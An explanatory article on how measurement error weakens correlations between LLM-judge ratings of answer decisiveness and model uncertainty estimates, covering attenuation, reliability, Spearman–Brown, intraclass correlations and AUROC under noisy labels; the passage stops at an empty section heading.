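# How measurement error weakens correlations between automated ratings and uncertainty estimates of AI models

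## What is being correlated, and what can go wrong in measuring it?

Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often measure two properties of the same outputs to see whether they are correlated. Both measurements contain error, which changes the result. In a simplified study, a researcher puts 1,000 questions to one model and keeps one answer to each. A second language model reads every answer and scores how confident it sounds from 1 to 10. "It is Canberra" gets a 9, and "I think it might be Canberra" gets a 4. The researcher then uses a separate procedure to estimate how uncertain the first model was about each answer, and reverses that scale so that a high number means high certainty. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.3.

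A correlation of 0.3 is weak, and we can't tell from it alone which of three explanations is right. The most obvious is that the model's tone is a poor guide to its certainty, which would matter to anyone who judges by tone whether to trust a chatbot. But the model's wording could also follow its certainty closely, if either measurement is noisy enough to weaken the correlation. Or the two may not be linked at all, and both measurements respond to something else, such as the length of the answer.

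A correlation coefficient, usually written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. It is computed by finding how many standard deviations each answer is above or below average on each scale, multiplying the two numbers, and averaging the products over all the answers. An answer raises *r* if it is above average on both scales or below average on both, and lowers *r* if it is above average on one and below on the other. If the scores on the two scales jointly follow a bell curve, *r* = 0.3 means that about 60% of the answers in the top half for confident tone are also in the top half for certainty, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

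With 1,000 answers, random variation in which questions are chosen leaves *r* uncertain only between about 0.24 and 0.36 (a 95% interval). Using 100,000 answers would remove almost all of that uncertainty, but it would not reduce the measurement error in each score, which is the concern here.

### The two instruments

The answers are scored by an automated rater, which most papers call an LLM (large language model) judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes such judges as central to modern evaluation. They are popular because they can score large sets of answers without human annotators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: the rater gives a single answer an absolute score, picks the better of two answers, or scores an answer against a reference answer. Its sample prompt for absolute scoring instructs the rater to reason step by step and then give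 a whole number from 1 to 10. The study above requires absolute scores because a correlation needs one number per answer. The rater scores each answer's decisiveness, meaning how confident its wording sounds.

The other variable in the correlation comes from an uncertainty estimator, a procedure that assigns a number to how unsure a model is. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts these procedures into four families, based on whether they use token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, the model's internal states, or the model's own assessment of its answer.

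A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so an estimator can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and treat a low product as a sign of uncertainty. However, the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at probability 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, and a hundred such tokens multiply to about 0.00003. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that researchers therefore usually normalise by length. For example, they can average the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives both answers the same score, equivalent to 0.9 per token. Length normalisation doesn't address the fact that a model can word the same fact in many ways. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities therefore mix variation in wording with uncertainty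 about meaning.

Estimators based on repeated samples put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness, and measure how far the answers agree. A well-known version, semantic entropy, first groups answers that mean the same thing. Suppose ten samples fall into groups of seven, two and one. In the simplest variant, which treats these counts as probabilities, the entropy (a standard measure of spread) is 0.80. If all ten agreed, it would be 0. These estimators assume that agreement indicates confidence. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) names this assumption the consistency hypothesis. Researchers usually estimate a model's intrinsic confidence, meaning its internal certainty in an answer, from repeated samples.

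Hidden-state probes, which need access to the model's internals, are small programs that researchers train on the numbers the model computes while it writes. They learn to tell the patterns behind right answers from those behind wrong ones. Researchers can get stated confidence without this access by asking the model how sure it is, for instance as a percentage. Kang and colleagues warn that this kind of self-assessment can inherit the model's biases.

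These families can disagree. For example, a model may give three different answers in ten samples and state 95% confidence in each. Studies also differ in where they draw the line between the two instruments. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) treats hedging words such as "probably" and "might" as an uncertainty estimate, whereas the study of 1,000 answers compares hedging with a separate estimate.

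### True score and error

The difficulty is much older than language models. In 1904 Charles Spearman, a former British army officer who was still a graduate student in psychology, published two papers in the *American Journal of Psychology*. Earlier investigators had compared simple laboratory tests with ratings of people's intelligence and had failed to find correlations. Spearman argued that the low correlations said more about the quality of the measurements than about the underlying relationship, according to the short biography by Revelle (2014), *Charles Spearman*. In "The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things" Spearman split an observed score into a true score and an error, proposed parallel tests as a way to find out how large the error is, and showed how to correct a correlation for it. The split is still the standard starting point:

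observed score = true score + error

Suppose the rater scores one answer five times and returns 6, 7, 6, 8 and 6. The answer's true score is the average over an unlimited number of such runs. If that average is 6.5, the errors of the five runs are −0.5, +0.5, −0.5, +1.5 and −0.5. Most studies run the rater only once per answer, so they can't show how far that score is from the true one. The measurement model assumes that the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the true scores. With two instruments, the simplest version also assumes that the errors of one are unrelated to the errors of the other, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

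A replicate is a repeated measurement of the same thing, and the researcher has to decide what counts as a repetition. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, distinguishes test-retest reliability, the stability of scores when the same instrument runs again, from parallel-forms reliability, the consistency of scores across prompts that mean the same thing. The two can differ greatly. A rater with its randomness switched off may return identical scores on every run, so that its error appears to be zero, but its scores may still change when the rating prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. If the researcher would have accepted either wording, that change is error too, and the true score is an average over wordings as well as runs. A claim that answers "sound confident" is hardly about one particular prompt, so it is usually right to count rewordings as replicates too.

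Uncertainty estimates can also vary when they are repeated. Ten new samples from the same model for the question above may fall into groups of five, four and one instead of seven, two and one, which raises the entropy from 0.80 to 0.94.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores, across the things measured, that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

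Reliability runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where they contain none. If the true scores of 1,000 answers have a variance of 3 and the rater's errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.75. If the same rater then scores 1,000 answers that all sound much alike, with a true variance of 1 and the same error variance, reliability falls to 0.5. Reliability therefore depends on both the rater and the answers, so a figure from one dataset may not apply to another.

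Independent error in either column pulls the observed correlation toward zero. Statisticians call this attenuation, and the two reliabilities determine how strong it is.

### Repeatable and wrong

An automated rater can be perfectly reliable and still be useless as a measure of decisiveness. For example, a rater might give one point for every twenty words, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10, whatever its instructions. It would give "It is Canberra" a 1 and two hundred words of "perhaps" and "it is hard to say" a 10. Its reliability would be 1 because each answer would get the same score on every run and under every wording of the prompt, while scores would vary across answers of different lengths.

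The missing property is validity, which is how closely an instrument's true score tracks the quality that the researcher wants to measure. The term "true score" is misleading here, because it refers only to the average score the rater would give, whether or not that average is meaningful. Those two hundred words of waffle have a true score of 10 because this rater would give them 10 on average.

Some scores closely match what they are meant to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, which a researcher can measure directly, with constructs such as mathematical reasoning or trustworthiness, which need a working definition and an indirect indicator. Decisiveness and intrinsic confidence are both constructs, so the validity of both measures in the study of 1,000 answers is open to question.

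Lin stresses that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores, never to the instrument itself. For example, scores from the rater that favors longer answers are a good measure of length, but not of quality. The same applies to agreement among samples. If a model makes the same mistake in all ten samples, its entropy is 0, which is a fair measure of how settled its answer is but a badly misleading measure of whether the answer is right.

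Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn validity into a pair of conditions that a researcher can test. A rater's verdict should stay put when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and it should move when a small edit changes that quality. For decisiveness, an extra paragraph of Australian geography in an equally flat tone should make no difference to "It is Canberra", while the word "possibly" should. The length rater gets both wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier work on raters tested only the first condition, which even a thermometer stuck at one reading would pass. (Such a thermometer has no reliability in the sense defined above, high or low: its readings have no variance to divide up. Plain agreement between repeated runs, which some papers report under the name of reliability, would still be perfect.)

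Another example is a rater that always prefers the first answer in a pair. It would get a perfect test-retest score, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) observe in *Reliability without Validity*, but its verdicts would carry no information about the answers. More runs do not fix this kind of fault, because repetition averages away only random error and the preference is systematic, a distinction drawn in the Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement. Systematic error can also create a spurious correlation as well as weaken a real one. If the length rater is compared with an estimator that also responds to length, such as the raw product of token probabilities, their scores may correlate even if tone and certainty are unrelated.

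Validity depends on reliability, but not the reverse. An instrument can be valid despite some noise, but one that returns only noise cannot measure anything.

### Answers, questions and models

A correlation is calculated across a set of units, one per row of the spreadsheet. In the study of 1,000 answers, each unit is an answer. The unit could instead be a question or a whole model, and the choice changes both what *r* means and how reliable the scores are.

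Kang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a particular answer from uncertainty about the question. Token probabilities measure the first, and semantic entropy measures the second because it describes the spread of answers the model might give. Suppose a researcher samples ten answers and keeps one whose meaning none of the others share. The rater scores the tone of that answer, while the entropy describes all ten. A low correlation across such cases may be partly due to this mismatch.

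A study can also correlate models rather than answers. For example, it could average the decisiveness scores and certainty estimates of each of 20 models over the same 1,000 questions, then correlate the 20 pairs of averages. This correlation measures whether models that sound surer overall are also more certain overall, and it can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each model. Suppose one model hedges nearly everything, with an average decisiveness of 4 and an average certainty of 0.8, while another states nearly everything flatly, with averages of 8 and 0.6. The firmer model is less certain on average, even though the firmer answers within each model may well be the more certain ones. If a study pools the answers of many models, its correlation mixes the two relationships and may not describe either accurately.

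Averaging also changes reliability. If the errors on individual answers are independent and have a variance of 1, the error in an average of 1,000 answers has a variance of 0.001. The Stanford AIMS Lab uses the same reasoning to explain how benchmarks with a hundred questions can rank models stably even though a single graded response reveals very little about a model. But if the rater consistently overrates one model's style, the same error enters all 1,000 of that model's scores and stays in the average. And if the models' true averages differ only slightly, even a small error can make up a large share of the variance among their measured averages.

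The reliability of single answers is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of model averages, and correcting a correlation across models requires the reliabilities of those averages. Estimates across models are also less precise because there are few models. A correlation of 0.3 has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.36 across 1,000 answers, but from about −0.16 to 0.66 across 20 models, so even its sign is uncertain.

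## How much does measurement error shrink an association?

If two instruments make independent errors, the correlation between their scores depends on the correlation between their true scores and on the two reliabilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

In the study of 1,000 answers, X is the rater's decisiveness score and Y is the certainty estimate. If their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.31, close to the weak correlation the researcher found.

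### Where the formula comes from

A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average, across answers, of the rating's deviation from its mean times the uncertainty estimate's deviation from its mean, in the original units of both scales. Measurement error doesn't change the covariance but increases the standard deviations, so the correlation shrinks.

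Each observed score is a true score plus an error, so the product of the two scores for one answer expands into four parts: true × true, true × error, error × true, and error × error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the last three parts average out to zero. The errors then make some products too large and others too small, but they don't change the covariance.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and squared errors can't cancel. The variance of the observed scores is therefore the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the share of that total that comes from the true scores, so the observed standard deviation equals the true one divided by the square root of the reliability. Dividing the same covariance by these larger standard deviations gives the formula.

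Suppose the rater's true scores have a variance of 3 and its errors a variance of 1, for a reliability of 0.75. The certainty estimates have a true variance of 0.03 and an error variance of 0.02, for a reliability of 0.6. If the true correlation is 0.8, the covariance is 0.24. Error raises the standard deviation of the ratings from 1.73 to 2 and that of the certainty estimates from 0.173 to 0.224, so the observed correlation is 0.24 ÷ (2 × 0.224), or 0.54.

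Yule (1927), in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, derives the same result by assuming that only the true values are correlated. Part of that assumption is true by definition. An answer's true score is its average over replicates, so its errors average zero and can't be correlated with the true scores of the same instrument. This holds even near the top of a 1-to-10 scale, where a score has more room to fall than to rise. It also holds if the rater's errors vary more on some answers than on others, though the formula then uses the average error variance. But if the two instruments' errors rise and fall together, the error × error part no longer averages zero, and the observed correlation can be larger than the true one.

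The table gives the observed correlation when the true correlation is 0.8.

| Reliability of X | Y: 0.3 | Y: 0.5 | Y: 0.7 | Y: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Measurement error reduces the observed correlation by a tenth even when both instruments have reliabilities of 0.9, and by half when both have reliabilities of 0.5. One good instrument can't make up for a bad one. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as only about 0.42.

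The "true correlation" in the formula is a correlation between true scores, so even perfect reliability would not make up for a rater's poor validity.

### The noise ceiling

Sometimes only one of the two measurements contains error. For example, a researcher might compare the rater's scores with the number of words in each answer, which a program can count exactly. The word count has a reliability of 1, so the observed correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the rater's reliability. Since a true correlation can't exceed 1, the observed one can't exceed that square root, called the noise ceiling, except by chance in a small sample.

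The ceiling is also the correlation between an instrument's observed scores and its true scores under the model in Moss (2019), *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*. Their covariance equals the variance of the true scores. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the observed scores, which is √reliability. A rater with reliability 0.58 has a ceiling of 0.76, and one with reliability 0.3 has a ceiling of 0.55.

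An error-free measure could correlate with the first rater's scores at up to 0.76, the square root of the rater's reliability of 0.58. Running the rater twice and correlating the two sets of scores gives the reliability itself, because both sets contain error. Using that correlation as the ceiling would therefore set it too low.

When two instruments are both noisy, the maximum observable correlation between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the maximum is 0.39. An observed correlation of 0.31 is about 80% of that maximum, although it looks weak on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

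### More answers or more runs

Attenuation and sampling error (the luck of which answers a study includes) can both make a correlation misleading, but they call for different remedies.

In the example where a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to 0.31, the 95% interval around the shrunken value runs from 0.12 to 0.48 with 100 answers, from 0.25 to 0.36 with 1,000, and from 0.30 to 0.32 with 100,000. None of these intervals contains 0.8, and the largest study is the most likely to convince a reader that the link is weak. Yule describes the gap as one that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen".

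More replicates do move the value. If the researcher runs the rater K times on each answer and averages the scores, the true variance stays the same while the error variance falls to 1/K of its former size. Writing ρ for the reliability of a single run, the reliability of the average is

reliability of K averaged runs = Kρ ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. For a single-run reliability of 0.58 and five runs, it gives a reliability of 2.9 ÷ 3.32, or about 0.87. The last column below shows how the extra runs change the observed correlation with a second instrument of reliability 0.5, if the true correlation is 0.8.

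| Runs averaged | Reliability of the rater's average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The second run of the rater adds about as much as the next three combined. After ten runs, more runs add almost nothing, and further improvement has to come from reducing error in the uncertainty estimates.

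A researcher with a budget of 5,000 rater calls could score 5,000 answers once each or 1,000 answers five times each. The first design would give a correlation of about 0.43, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.45. The second would give about 0.53, with a wider interval from 0.48 to 0.57. The first is better for detecting whether there is any link, because its interval lies further from zero relative to its width. The second is better for judging how strong the link is, because its estimate is closer to 0.8, though still well below it.

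The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that each run makes a fresh error. Suppose that, out of a total variance of 1, true scores account for 0.58, random variation between runs for 0.12, and the prompt's wording for 0.30, because each wording happens to favor some answers over others. Five runs of one prompt shrink only the 0.12, and reliability rises from 0.58 to 0.64. Running five different wordings once each shrinks both kinds of error and gives the full 0.87. (A wording that makes the rater stricter on every answer by the same amount does no harm here, since a correlation ignores the average level of the scores.)

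The formula applies to only some ways of collecting more data. It works for averaging five separate entropy estimates, each from ten samples, but not for pooling the 50 samples into one estimate, because entropy isn't an average of separate scores for the samples. The pooled estimate will usually be more reliable than one from ten samples, but a researcher has to measure by how much.

### Regression slopes

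Errors in the two instruments affect a regression slope differently. If a researcher fits a line that predicts decisiveness from certainty, the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of certainty alone. In the example with a covariance of 0.24, the true slope is 0.24 ÷ 0.03 = 8, so decisiveness rises by 0.8 points for each extra 0.1 of certainty. Error in the certainty estimates raises their variance from 0.03 to 0.05 and cuts the slope to 4.8, which is the true slope times the predictor's reliability of 0.6. Statisticians call this effect regression dilution.

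Error in the rater's scores leaves that slope at 4.8 but makes it less precise, because the points scatter further above and below the line. If the researcher reverses the regression and predicts certainty from decisiveness, the rater's errors shrink the slope and the estimator's don't. The slope falls from 0.08 to 0.06, in proportion to the rater's reliability of 0.75.

Measurement error in either variable weakens a correlation, because a correlation treats the two variables symmetrically. Its square is the product of the two regression slopes, one for predicting each variable from the other. Without error, the slopes here are 8 and 0.08, so their product is 0.64 and the correlation is 0.8. With error in both variables, the slopes are 4.8 and 0.06, so their product is 0.288 and the correlation is about 0.54.

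The diluted slope of 4.8 gives better predictions of an answer's tone from a single noisy certainty estimate, as long as future estimates are equally noisy. The slope of 8 describes how tone varies with the true scores.

### Rank correlations

Apart from sampling error, the attenuation formula is exact for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Its derivation uses only variances and covariances, so the scores don't have to follow a bell curve. Many papers instead report Spearman's correlation, which replaces each score with its rank. The formula is only an approximation for Spearman's correlation.

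Even when errors in the scores are independent of the true scores, the resulting errors in rank depend on the true rank, contrary to the assumption in the derivation. The answer with the highest true score can only move down in rank, and the one with the lowest can only move up. An error of a given size also moves an answer past more neighbors where scores are crowded than where they are sparse.

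If all the scores and errors are normally distributed, measurement error shrinks rank correlations by almost the same factor as Pearson correlations. For example, if it halves a Pearson correlation from 0.8 to 0.4, the corresponding rank correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.38, close to the 0.39 that halving would give.

The approximation is much worse for lopsided data. Suppose 900 answers have true certainty scores between 9.8 and 10, the other 100 are spread evenly from 0 to 9.8, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 (on a scale that allows scores above 10). The reliability is 0.92, mostly because the 100 lower-scoring answers add so much true variance. But the measured order of the 900 is almost pure noise, and pairs within that group make up 81% of all pairs. A researcher who plugs 0.92 into the formula will badly underestimate how much a rank correlation can shrink.

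### AUROC with wrong labels

Much of the research on uncertainty estimates uses AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect estimator gives 1. To calculate it, researchers must label each answer right or wrong, often with an automated rater that compares the answer with a reference.

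Some of those labels will be wrong. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the probability that an answer labelled "right" is right, and NPV (negative predictive value) the probability that an answer labelled "wrong" is wrong. Suppose PPV is 0.9, NPV is 0.8 and the true AUROC is 0.80. Computing the observed AUROC amounts to drawing one answer at random from each labelled group and checking how often the "wrong" one has the higher uncertainty score. Each of the two labels may be correct or incorrect, so there are four possible cases.

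| "Right" label | "Wrong" label | How often | Chance that the "wrong" answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Correct | Mistaken | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Mistaken | Correct | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Mistaken | Mistaken | 0.02 | 0.20 |

In the second case both answers are really right, and in the third both are really wrong. The two are then random draws from the same group, and either is equally likely to have the higher score. In the last case the labels are the wrong way round, so the chance is 1 minus the true AUROC. Multiplying each chance by how often it occurs and adding up gives 0.71. In general:

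observed AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

The derivation requires the chance of a mistaken label to be the same at every uncertainty score among answers that are actually right, and likewise among answers that are actually wrong. PPV and NPV measure how often labels match the truth, so the AUROC shrinks even if the rater mislabels the same answers on every run.

Some mistakes come from the dataset. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trivia question that asks what kodkods, margays, oncillas and caracals are types of. The reference answer is "(Wild) at", apparently a garbled "wild cat", and the paper's raters disagreed about whether to accept a model's answer.

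In *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved an equivalent formula for training classifiers on labels that are sometimes wrong. Their version uses the share of mistakes among positive labels (1 − PPV) and among negative labels (1 − NPV). Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a special case, in which each label flips with the same probability p and half the answers are right. PPV and NPV are then both 1 − p, so the multiplier is 1 − 2p.

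Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) also give the general algebra in an appendix to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They call the two probabilities TPR and TNR (true positive rate and true negative rate) but define them as PPV and NPV. TPR and TNR usually refer to the reverse conditional probabilities, which are the share of truly right answers labeled "right" and the share of truly wrong answers labeled "wrong".

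#### "Unbiased" in one place and biased in another

Independent label errors bias AUROC toward 0.5, as the appendix of the same paper states. The main text describes AUROC under these errors as "noisy but unbiased", which is incorrect in the statistical sense. An unbiased estimate would average out to the true value over many studies, and this one averages 0.71 when the true value is 0.80. Ielanskyi and colleagues add that the estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the true value as the number of answers grows.

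The main text seems to use "unbiased" to mean that the errors don't favor any uncertainty estimator over another, as it says a sentence later. Scores shrink toward 0.5 whenever some labels are wrong and the true AUROC isn't already 0.5, although the text mentions this only as a possibility "in the worst case".

On one set of labelled answers, PPV and NPV are the same for every estimator, so all the AUROCs shrink toward 0.5 by the same factor. The gaps between estimators shrink too, so a study needs more answers to tell them apart. Santilli and colleagues conclude that the ranking of estimators stays the same on average, under a condition that amounts to PPV + NPV being greater than 1. This conclusion also depends on independent errors, but in their experiments the mistakes of several common labelling methods depended on answer length, as did some uncertainty scores.

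#### Comparing models

Comparisons between models don't have the same protection, because PPV and NPV depend on how often the model is right. For example, a rater might mislabel 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a model is nearly always right, the group labelled "wrong" can then contain more mislabelled right answers than wrong answers.

Real differences in accuracy are large enough for this to matter. Ielanskyi and colleagues report accuracies on two question-answering datasets, CoQA and SQuAD, for the base version of Meta's Llama-3 8B and the version that Meta trained further to follow instructions. The table combines those accuracies with the assumptions that the rater has the 10% error rates above and that the true AUROC is 0.80 in every row.

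| Dataset and version | Accuracy | PPV | NPV | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, base | 54% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| CoQA, instruction-trained | 86% | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| SQuAD, base | 74% | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD, instruction-trained | 94% | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

On both datasets, the same estimator with the same true performance appears to work worse on the more accurate model. A reader could easily conclude that training a model to follow instructions had damaged its uncertainty estimates, when only the mix of right and wrong answers had changed. Because of the naming problem, a reader might also put the rater's usual true positive and true negative rates, both 0.9, into the formula and expect an AUROC of 0.74 in every row.

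When a model is mostly wrong, higher accuracy has the opposite effect. The observed AUROC would rise as accuracy rose from 10% toward 50%, because these error rates lower it least when right and wrong answers are equally common.

#### Repeating the labels

Using several raters can reduce the shrinkage, but only if the researcher combines their labels before computing the AUROC. Suppose half the answers are right and each of three raters mislabels 15% of them, independently of the others. With one rater's labels, a true AUROC of 0.80 shrinks to about 0.71, and averaging the three raters' AUROCs doesn't raise it. Taking a majority vote on each answer cuts the error rate to 6%, which raises the AUROC to 0.76. In practice raters often make the same mistakes, so the vote would help less.

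Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend computing an AUROC for each rater and averaging the results. They found that using four raters instead of one roughly halves the standard deviation of the estimate. Averaging also makes the result less dependent on the choice of rater, but it does not reduce the shrinkage caused by independent label errors.

#### Noise in the uncertainty scores

The label formula doesn't account for noise in the uncertainty scores, which also lowers the AUROC. Suppose the true uncertainty scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, and the AUROC is 0.80. If measurement error doubles the variance within each group, the distributions overlap more and the AUROC falls to 0.72. Labels with a PPV of 0.9 and an NPV of 0.8 would lower it further, to 0.66.

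## How reliable are automated raters, and how is that measured?

Correcting a correlation for the rater's errors requires an estimate of the rater's reliability. Published estimates range from 0.15 to 0.98, and from 0.15 to 0.75 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Much of the difference comes from which answers the researchers scored and what they counted as a repetition.

### Which variation counts as error

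Rerunning the prompt, rewording it, or switching to a different rater model or a newer version of the same one can change an answer's score. If the rater compares two answers, swapping their order may also change the result.

Which of these changes count as error depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is only that one rater, with one prompt, gives higher decisiveness scores when the answering model is more certain, then only the variation between reruns is error. If the claim is that answers sound more confident when the model is more certain, then differences between prompts and between capable raters are error too.

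In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Because every model scored every essay, the variance in the scores can be separated by source.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 14,552 | 60% |
| Some raters are stricter overall | 4,048 | 17% |
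| Raters disagree about particular essays or topics | 3,716 | 15% |
| The same rater gives different scores on reruns | 1,877 | 8% |

For a claim about one of these raters, its peculiar opinions of particular essays are part of its true scores, and only the reruns are error. Its reliability is then (14,552 + 3,716) ÷ (14,552 + 3,716 + 1,877), or 0.91 on average. If the claim extends to other raters, their disagreements about particular essays become error as well, and reliability falls to 14,552 ÷ 20,145, or 0.72. (This treats the disagreements as independent errors, although models can share mistakes.)

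Neither figure includes differences in the raters' strictness, which don't affect a correlation if one rater scores every essay. The 12 raters' average scores differed by up to 219 points, yet their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. If the researcher instead divided the essays among the raters at random, strictness would matter, and reliability would be 14,552 ÷ 24,193, or 0.60.

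Changing the model version can have the same effect as adding a second rater. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a provider switched versions halfway through a study, that shift would add about 4,400 to the variance of the scores, more than twice the variance between reruns.

### Computing an intraclass correlation

The usual way to estimate reliability from repeated scores is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Suppose a rater scores four answers three times each.

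| Answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The three scores for each answer have a variance of 1, which is the estimate of the error variance. The four averages have a variance of 4.67, but an average of three runs still contains a third of the error variance. Subtracting 0.33 leaves 4.33 as the estimate of the true variance, so reliability is 4.33 ÷ (4.33 + 1), or 0.81. With K runs per answer, the general formula is

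ICC = (B − W) ÷ (B + (K − 1)W)

where W is the average variance within an answer and B is K times the variance of the averages. Here that is (14 − 1) ÷ (14 + 2), which is again 0.81.

Papers often report an ICC(2,1) or an ICC(3,1). The 1 means the figure applies to a single score rather than an average of several. The first number matters when the columns are different wordings or raters. Suppose the second column came from a stricter wording that took another 2 points off every answer. ICC(3,1) would stay at 0.81 because it excludes differences in overall strictness, while ICC(2,1) would fall to 0.57 because it includes them as error. If one wording scores all the answers in a study, ICC(3,1) is the right choice for correcting a correlation. For reruns of a single prompt, the two are usually close because no run is consistently stricter than another.

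An ICC estimated from a few answers is imprecise. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a space-mission design problem five times each. The ICC was 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.87. Across that interval, correcting an observed correlation of 0.3 for the rater's errors alone would give values from 0.32 to 0.39. The average of all five runs had a reliability of 0.94, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts.

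### The same rater on different answers

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored two answers to each of 29 tasks 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Researchers can't assume these figures hold for other datasets, because the study deliberately used pairs of good answers that were hard to tell apart. The first answers averaged 9.3 out of 10 and the second 9.4. Statisticians call this lack of variation in true scores "range restriction." The errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or a variance of 0.36. If the same raters made errors of that size on answers whose true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, their reliability would be 4 ÷ (4 + 0.36), or 0.92. But the errors might be larger on those answers, because the 10-point maximum limits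 how far an error can raise a score that is already near 10.

Range restriction probably also explains some of the lowest published figures. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems that research a question and write a report, had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each report five times. On one part of the benchmark, the ICC was 0.30 for reports by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.15 for reports by GPT-5.4. Repeated scores of the same report varied by similar amounts in the two sets (16% and 18% of the average score), so GPT-5.4's ICC was probably lower mostly because its reports were closer in quality.

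At the other extreme, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score how misaligned other models' answers were, and found an ICC of 0.98 over three runs. The table compares these single-run figures and the noise ceilings they imply.

| Rater | What it scored | ICC | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Misalignment in answers | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Good answers to 29 tasks | 0.77 | 0.88 |
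| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 solutions by GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Good answers to 29 tasks | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 reports by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 reports by GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

All of these describe reruns of one rater. In the misalignment study, the two raters' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60. The figure of 0.98 is therefore much too high for a claim about misalignment as any capable rater would score it.

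Instead of an ICC, some papers report how often repeated scores are identical. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that call for lists of facts, the model GPT-OSS-120B scored the answers of three Claude models five times. Between 86% and 90% of answers got the same score every time. This agreement rate is not a reliability coefficient, because it doesn't account for how much the answers differ from one another.

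Between the same runs, each Claude model's average score changed by at most 0.0017, while the averages of any two models differed by at least 0.027. Rerun error would therefore hardly affect a correlation across models that far apart, even if it weakened a correlation across individual answers.

### Verdicts between two answers

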